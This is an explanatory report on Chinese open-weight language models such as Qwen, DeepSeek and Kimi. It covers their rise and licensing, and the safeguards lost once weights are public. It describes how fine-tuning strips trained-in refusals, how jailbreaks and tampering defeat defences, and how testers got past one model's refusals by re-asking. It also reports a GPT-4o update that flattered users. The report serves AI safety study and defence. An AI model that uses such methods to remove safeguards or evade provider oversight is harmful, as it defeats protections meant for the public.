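# Chinese open-weight language models and the control of capable AI

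## What are open-weight models, and why do so many of the best come from China?

An open-weight language model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model, change it and pass it on without asking the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading American companies do not release the weights of their strongest models. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). The best of these trail the frontier, meaning the strongest models at a given time, by a matter of months.

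### Weights, harnesses and agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns a text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In training, the developer runs this procedure over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights each time to make the right token slightly more probable. What the model learns about grammar, chemistry or programming is stored in the weights. The program that does the multiplying is short and generic by comparison, so a person who has the weights has nearly the whole model.

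The files are large, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Rounding them to four bits each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights to compute any one token because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides parts of the network into many sections and sends each token through a few of them. This saves computation but not storage. Running a model on hardware that one owns or rents is called self-hosting. People without the hardware can use an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them.

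Having the weights also makes it possible to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Companies and public bodies use it, along with heavier retraining, to adapt a general model to their needs. For instance, Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Qwen, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

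In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, to imitate R1's step-by-step problem solving at a lower running cost. (The brief, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the DigiChina project, is the fullest short account of the Chinese open-weight developers up to the end of 2025.) Distillation needs only the stronger model's answers, not its weights, so a developer can also distil a closed model.

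A model by itself only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Together they form an agent, which can carry out many steps without a person intervening. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall's article in Scientific American, reports that Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, sees much of the danger in the harness. An agent that can run code may be able to try breaking into a computer, while a chatbot can only describe how. Anyone can write or download a harness, and the owner of a self-hosted model can connect it to whichever one they choose.

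### Open-weight, open-source and closed

Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests through an app or a programming interface (API) to servers run by the developer or a licensed partner. That provider can log requests, filter them, close accounts and tighten its rules overnight. Someone who uses published weights doesn't have to go through such a provider.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although journalists, officials and developers use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition requires, among other things, a detailed account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Without one, outsiders can use and alter these models but cannot rebuild them or directly check what they were trained on.

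A model's licence sets out what downloaders may legally do with it. The MIT License, which DeepSeek chose for R1 and Z.ai for GLM-4.5, is one of the most permissive. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the work, provided that copies include the copyright notice and licence text. It disclaims all warranty, does not prohibit specific uses and does not require users to report anything to the developer. Apache 2.0, the licence of Qwen3, is similar but also explicitly permits use of the developer's patents.

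These terms were looser than some from 2024, when Alibaba restricted some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research and DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Moonshot has been slightly more restrictive than the others. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was MIT with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to credit the model. K3.1 Pro comes under Moonshot's own licence, which the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists only as "kimi-k3.1-pro".

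### How Chinese developers came to lead

Chinese laboratories started from behind. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and the next month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Chinese laboratories responded by building on the American company Meta's open-weight Llama models and their architecture. For a while the rest of the world did much the same. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 open language models and divides the time since ChatGPT into three periods. The French company Mistral led the first, and Meta's Llama 3 led the second. Chinese models took the lead in the third, beginning with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

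DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. Investors had not expected a Chinese start-up to come so close to the American companies at such low cost, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock-market history. Meinhardt and colleagues say R1 appealed to users because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, rather than because it was the best model for every purpose.

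Other Chinese companies followed within months. Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, turned to open release between February and July 2025, according to *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* by Hugging Face, the American company whose website is the main place for sharing models. Baidu's change was more striking because its chief executive had been one of the most outspoken Chinese advocates of closed models. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 came out in July. By early December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Developers can game such leaderboards, as the Stanford brief warns, but that could hardly explain so broad a lead.

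China leads in open models partly because American companies have chosen not to publish many of theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their flagships, and Meta, once the default source of open models, published little in the year to March 2026. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while in five of those months no original American one reached 130 billion. These figures come from a Hugging Face survey, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations released in that time were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or adapted to particular chips. Size is a poor measure of how capable a model is, but training at this scale is expensive, and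 few American companies were paying to train models this large for open release.

The Chinese models DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 followed in 2026, and on 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model up to then, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Moonshot released its successor K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 24 October and published its weights on 5 November. At the time, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, which estimates from real users' sessions how well models carry out long tasks.

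Not every Chinese flagship model is open. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights, so customers can use it only through the company's own API and apps (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). This is limited evidence of a shift away from open weights. Alibaba had published the weights of a Max model only once before, with Qwen3.8-Max in August, and it plans to open the smaller members of the Qwen4 family, according to a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Qwen4-Max is also not clearly stronger than the best open model. Alibaba reports coding results above those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but in its own charts for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scores 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scores 67.2.

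### Why the companies publish

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets its competitors use the result. Analysts and the companies give mostly commercial reasons for publishing them anyway. Open release helps a little-known laboratory gain credibility among researchers and attract users abroad, including customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. Some of those users may later pay for other products. Alibaba is the clearest case, since it is China's leading cloud provider and can sell computing, support and business software around its Qwen models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's open releases as an infrastructure strategy, in which other developers reuse a family of models in many sizes as a component. At the end of 2025, Meinhardt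 and colleagues found that the developers still relied on indirect income and called the long-term viability of their strategies uncertain.

Low pricing is part of the same strategy. According to Xinhua, Moonshot charged about a third as much for access to K3 as Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5. Once a model's weights are public, any inference host can sell access to it, and that competition should keep the price near the cost of running the model. It also puts pressure on rivals that charge for only slightly better models, and on Chinese rivals to publish their own weights, which is part of why Baidu did so. However, low prices and open weights don't always go together. Qwen4-Max is closed and costs only $4.50 per million output tokens, and in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase for an open model in Mozilla's records.

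American export controls have left Chinese developers short of chips. The shortage pushed them towards designs that need less computation, above all the mixture of experts, and those designs make a model more attractive to anyone with limited hardware. It also leaves them with less capacity to serve customers around the world. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own and appear to rely on other companies' infrastructure to deploy their models. Publishing the weights suits them because the people who download a model provide the chips to run it.

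The Chinese government has promoted open source since its 2017 AI development plan, and more recent policy encourages universities to consider counting open-source contributions alongside publications when they judge academic performance. Abroad, Chinese diplomats present open models as fair access to technology, in contrast to American export controls, and Xinhua has similarly written of a Western "oligopoly" that monopolises the benefits of AI. But this encouragement falls well short of direction. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and its founder was invited to a symposium with Premier Li Qiang only after V3 had made the company known. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max eleven days before People's Daily ran an article praising open models. Commercial interest explains that decision better than state policy does, and it could lead other companies to do the same.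 Government support could also weaken. Meinhardt and colleagues thought that a serious accident or a security scare might bring quick restrictions, and by late 2026 Chinese developers and officials had begun to discuss limits on release.

### How many people use them

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to the model they select, publishes one of the few running counts of actual use. Mozilla found that in August 2026, seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used models, measured in tokens, were Chinese and open-weight. An eighth was open-weight but not Chinese. The count covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that contract directly with Anthropic, and hospitals that run Qwen on their own servers. Developers who use a marketplace are also probably more willing than most to switch to the cheapest model.

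Downloads give a broader but less precise picture. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models from Hugging Face by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. China had overtaken the United States only in the summer of 2025. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated tests and bots add to the count repeatedly, while a company that fetches a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. The figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform. Lambert and Brand still trust the direction of the trend, because the other usage data they could find pointed the same way. The totals are less reliable. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology puts worldwide downloads of Chinese models at more than 10 billion, which can hardly have been counted the same way.

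Download counts are also a poor guide to the use of the models that cause the most worry. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. Many of the small ones could run on a phone. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a rack of expensive processors, so its direct users are mostly inference hosts, companies, laboratories and governments, while a much larger public uses it through the hosts. Trying a model is also easier than relying on it. In a survey of developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the rate of reaching finished products was 12 percentage points lower for open models.

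Nobody has a complete record of who runs these models or what they use them for, and nobody can compile one once the weights are released. This raises concern because the models can now do serious work, their developers cannot recall the copies, and people can use them without anyone monitoring.

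## What control is lost when weights are published, and can any be built into the model?

Suppose someone wants a language model's help breaking into a hospital's computer network. If the model is closed, the request has to pass through the provider's servers, and the provider can intervene before, during and after the answer. If the person runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the main remaining obstacle is the model's training to refuse, which anyone with the weights can remove. Researchers have been trying to build more durable safeguards into the weights. The best method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This makes some kinds of knowledge slower to restore, though doing so often still takes few resources, and the method is poorly suited to general skills such as programming.

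### One request, two routes

On a closed service, the user first needs an account, and the provider can check who is opening it. Each request then goes through an input filter, often a small model that classifies requests as safe or dangerous. If a dangerous request gets through, the main model may still decline it, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. If the model answers, an output filter can block the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also keep logs, which may reveal a user who has split one attack into twenty harmless-looking questions, and it can close that user's account.

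Providers can correct their mistakes later, too. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusals, the provider can retrain the model or tighten the filters, and the change applies to every user at once. It can also withdraw a model. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

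None of these measures is reliable by itself. Attackers who had ten tries still got past models' safeguards about half the time (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). But a provider uses several measures together, so a jailbreak that gets past both the filters and the refusals still leaves a record in the logs, and the provider can act on it the next day.

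On a self-hosted copy, very little of this is left:

| Control on a closed service | What happens to it on a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Gone. Nobody needs an account to run a file they already have. |
| Input and output filters | Optional. Developers can publish filters alongside a model, but users can leave them out. |
| Trained-in refusals | Present at first, because they are part of the weights. Users can train them away. |
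| Logs | Gone, unless the user chooses to keep them. |
| Account bans | Gone. There is no account to close. |
| Later fixes | They reach only the users who install the new version. |
| Withdrawal of the model | It stops downloads from the developer's own page. Existing copies go on working. |

Inference hosts fall in between, since they can put some of these checks back if they want to.

Chinese developers don't dispute the list, and Z.ai wrote a very similar one with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that once the weights are out, the developer can no longer watch for abuse or trace a harmful act to whoever committed it. It adds that the developer loses control over hidden marks, which matters for fraud and propaganda. A closed provider can attach these marks to generated text, images or video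 so that others can recognise the content as AI-made, but someone who runs the model locally can switch the marking off.

### Release works in one direction

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has an exact copy that works offline and can be passed on. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have replaced the copies already in use. Taking down the official page would only have made the files harder to find.

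Losing control of published weights matters for ordinary faults as well as deliberate misuse. Many products may use the same few open models, so a bias or security weakness in one model affects every product that uses it, and each company has to decide for itself whether to install a fix.

A developer therefore has to assess a model's risks before release, including those it could pose after other people have fine-tuned it and connected it to better tools. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should react to earlier warning signs than closed ones do, because no filter or access rule can make up for a misjudgement after release.

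Altered copies of a model spread as easily as the original. One skilled person can strip out the refusals and upload the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Size limits this somewhat. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models take expensive hardware and expertise to run or fine-tune, so they expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. That is a fair point about models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the fine-tuning has to succeed only once, and people without the hardware can rent it.

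### Why refusals come off so easily

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge and trains it to refuse some requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes this safety training as a "wrapper" that often suppresses abilities without removing them. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing takes little data or computing, and it doesn't require teaching the model skills such as how to break into a network.

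The most systematic test of this is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tried nine forms of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers searched for the settings that did the most damage. They counted only results that left the model's general ability largely intact, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is little use to a criminal. At least one attack worked on every model.

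A company may also weaken a model's refusals without noticing when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless records, as Tse and colleagues warn. On a closed service, the provider's filters would still be running. A company that hosts its own model has to know that it needs to test the model again after fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried several ways to make safety training harder to undo. In one, the developer simulates attacks during training, changing the model as a malicious user might, and adjusts the weights until the attacks work less well. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful text triggers internal activity unrelated to the original pattern, while harmless text is processed as before. The model then tends to produce nonsense on the forbidden subject where an ordinary model would answer. "Unlearning"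 is the general term for methods that try to remove specific knowledge from a finished model.

Defences against hostile fine-tuning do much worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. The gap probably comes from how inventors test. A defence trained against one kind of attack may withstand that kind but fail against a slightly different one, and changing the attacker's settings can be enough to defeat it. Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues attacked were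 versions of Llama 3 with such defences added, and the attacks succeeded on all five.

Defences that last longer tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general, which few developers would accept in a model they hope people will adopt.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If post-training can't remove knowledge reliably, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. (They used published, fairly harmless material as a stand-in for the truly dangerous kind.)

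Their filter worked in two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed those with hardly any, which were more than 90% of the documents. The team then used a small language model, trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, to choose which of the rest to keep. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

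They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted biology, which didn't let them compare the possible answers side by side. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The team next tried to teach them the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training defences did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not restore the biology.

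Filtering has a large weakness, however, because a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered questions about the filtered-out biology well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages for itself. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of their defences withstood supplied passages combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. This is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where a capable model might help by finding, comparing and explaining hundreds of papers.

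Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning also takes little computing time. The team's four fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter costs less than $100, treating the end of that test as the point at which the lost ability is back. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues think getting those texts could become the main bottleneck, because the dataset they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and material on actual weapons would be harder to assemble. But they also say that nobody knows how good such a dataset would have to be.

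### What later experiments found

Three further studies, all from 2026, together suggest that filtering works, especially in larger models, but that fine-tuning can still reverse it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens in the training data. Their filter hid only the medical words, so the model could still learn from the rest of a document. A filter that works on whole documents would have to keep or discard an entire page about growing vegetables, even if only one sentence mentioned salmonella. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent was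 about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which matters because the models that cause concern are far larger than these.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering outlasted unlearning when they fine-tuned the models on medical text, but the margin depended heavily on the filtering method. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, well short of the tenfold advantage that O'Brien's team had measured. The two experiments used different models and compared filtering with different defences, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the tenfold figure. The models with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did, despite the worry that a model that has never seen a subject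 might be hard to teach to refuse questions about it.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, got the most discouraging result. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from sequences of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. The team removed viral proteins from the training data. Their models, which had up to three billion weights, became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences and recovered almost all of the lost performance. This cost at most about $80 in rented computing for the largest model, though the cost rose with model size. The attackers had exactly the data that the filter had removed, but that is plausible for proteins because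 the sequences come from a public database.

The third study combined filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed a suggestion from Casper and colleagues that defences against tampering might last longer if developers applied them during pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training data but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting these documents. A model of about a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning as one with filtering alone before it could predict medical research papers as well as an unfiltered model. For their smallest model the factor was three, so this method also seems to work better on larger models.

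Even with the 20-fold increase, the attack took only about two million tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. The models were small and had limited medical knowledge, which made it easier to catch up with the unfiltered one. The suppressed model also still did worse on medical questions after it had caught up at predicting text. The result is better evidence that developers should start early than that they have a working safeguard.

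### Why biology is easier to leave out than programming

Filtering works when the unwanted knowledge is precise and comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data, as is the case for much of dangerous biology. A model is unlikely to work out an obscure laboratory technique from unrelated text, so removing the specialist literature leaves a gap in its knowledge that most users never notice.

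Filtering training data can backfire, however, when it targets general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude, or going along with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge. A model can pick up such behaviour from almost any text, and may need some bad examples to learn what to avoid.

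Programming is harder still to filter, because it is one of the main things people want from these models, and Bengio and colleagues note that the same ability can also be used for cyberattacks. A programmer looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as one looking for a flaw to exploit. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair that filtering may be unable to separate. A developer could remove tutorials on writing malicious software, but the model would still learn how programs and networks function, and could work out a good deal from that. When OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking, they saw mostly general failures, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a promising approach. If general weaknesses are what limit a model, ordinary progress in building agents will make it better at hacking, whatever its developer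 has removed from the training data.

Even in biology, filtering has a drawback, because a model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses is less useful to people who develop vaccines. A closed provider can give trusted customers the missing information or access to a second, unfiltered model, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to choose one version for everybody.

### Testing the worst case before release

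Developers can't prevent tampering, but they can try to find out how bad the result would be before deciding whether to publish. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Earlier safety reports had mostly measured how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, which shows little about what determined people could do with it. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model for harm themselves, assuming an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

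The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability hardly suffered. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking, two dangerous subjects. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges of the kind used in security competitions.

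The biology training made a clear difference, partly because the model no longer refused. But the altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by a single point. In tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking training achieved little. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

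OpenAI called its threshold for concern "High" capability. In biology, this meant that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers judged gpt-oss below that level in both subjects, even after the harmful fine-tuning. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

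Such a test can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their harness was basic and that they never tried restoring the biology data that had been filtered out. An outsider might do better on any of these, particularly with the better tools available a year or two later. On the other hand, the researchers did no harmful fine-tuning on the rival open models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

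OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut back in this way, and found no clear effect on gpt-oss's biology scores. This doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it. But it does mean that a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence without details and a test.

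OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly by arguing that the marginal risk was small, meaning that the model added little to what people could already do with other open models. But every developer can truthfully say this of a model slightly better than the last one, and after ten such releases the public has a model that nobody would have agreed to publish in one step. Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

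Few developers have publicly followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025, and found a test of this kind only for gpt-oss. None of the ten reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Six mentioned removing unsafe data, but Alibaba's report on Qwen3 covered it in at most three sentences, and the reports on DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 didn't mention it. Developers may have taken precautions that they didn't report.

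### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. The most basic is whether anyone can make tampering difficult enough to matter. Safeguards that survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning would be a great improvement on what exists, but those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Protection might then depend entirely on how hard it is to get the right data, which researchers haven't measured. No one has a defence that works against search tools and also survives fine-tuning.

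It is also unclear how well filtering would work in much larger models. The largest language models in the filtering experiments described above had 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many. So far, filtering seems to have more effect as models grow, which is encouraging. But a larger model may also need less material to learn from, so the few documents a filter misses may be enough, or it may piece together a dangerous method from harmless sources. To find out, researchers would have to train very large models several times, which only a handful of companies can afford.

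Developers can keep a little control for longer in some ways. A developer can first offer a model only through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights, so such a delay is commercially possible, though twelve days is not long to discover a serious problem. A developer can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, which would help investigators identify which model someone had used, but existing marks often disappear when people compress the model, fine-tune it or merge it with another.

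The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of all these safeguards a key gap in the evidence. Developers have begun to use some of them in releases, but it is still hard to measure how well they would withstand a real attacker. Casper and colleagues add that companies have little commercial reason to fund the research. A safeguard in an open model can only make misuse harder, and the developer pays to build it while the benefit goes mostly to others.

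## How far behind the strongest closed models are they?

In hacking tests, the best Chinese open-weight models do about as well as the strongest closed models did four to seven months earlier. The latest broad estimates of general ability put the lag at about four months. Closed models became much stronger in the second half of 2026, and a lag measured in months doesn't show the size of that improvement.

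### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many hard benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level. But the strongest closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so an open-weight model can have a short lag and still be much less capable.

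The estimated lag can also depend on a very small difference in scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale published by the research group Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, which suggests a lag of about five months. But GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6's margin of error ran from 148 to 159. If Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 were equally capable, the lag was more than eight months. Averages over several models are steadier, but a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

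The estimated gap depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions are secret, and 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. This is probably partly because public questions end up in training data, or because developers tune their models for the tests that customers look at. The analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

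### The British study of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was its first public study of the lag. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When each model came out, AISI thought it might be the best open-weight model at hacking.

The first part had 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a weakness in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,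 the best closed models of four months before. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could combine such skills into a whole attack. AISI used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even at release.

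AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek's model was further behind at carrying out a whole attack.

Both models were much cheaper than their closed counterparts. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. (AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so actual costs may differ.)

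AISI trusts the range result less than the result on the narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or fails to keep track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. Refusals hardly interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, usually one that involved reverse-engineering a program, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

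### Kimi K3 and the best American models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the next candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and with the American models that were best at hacking.

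| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
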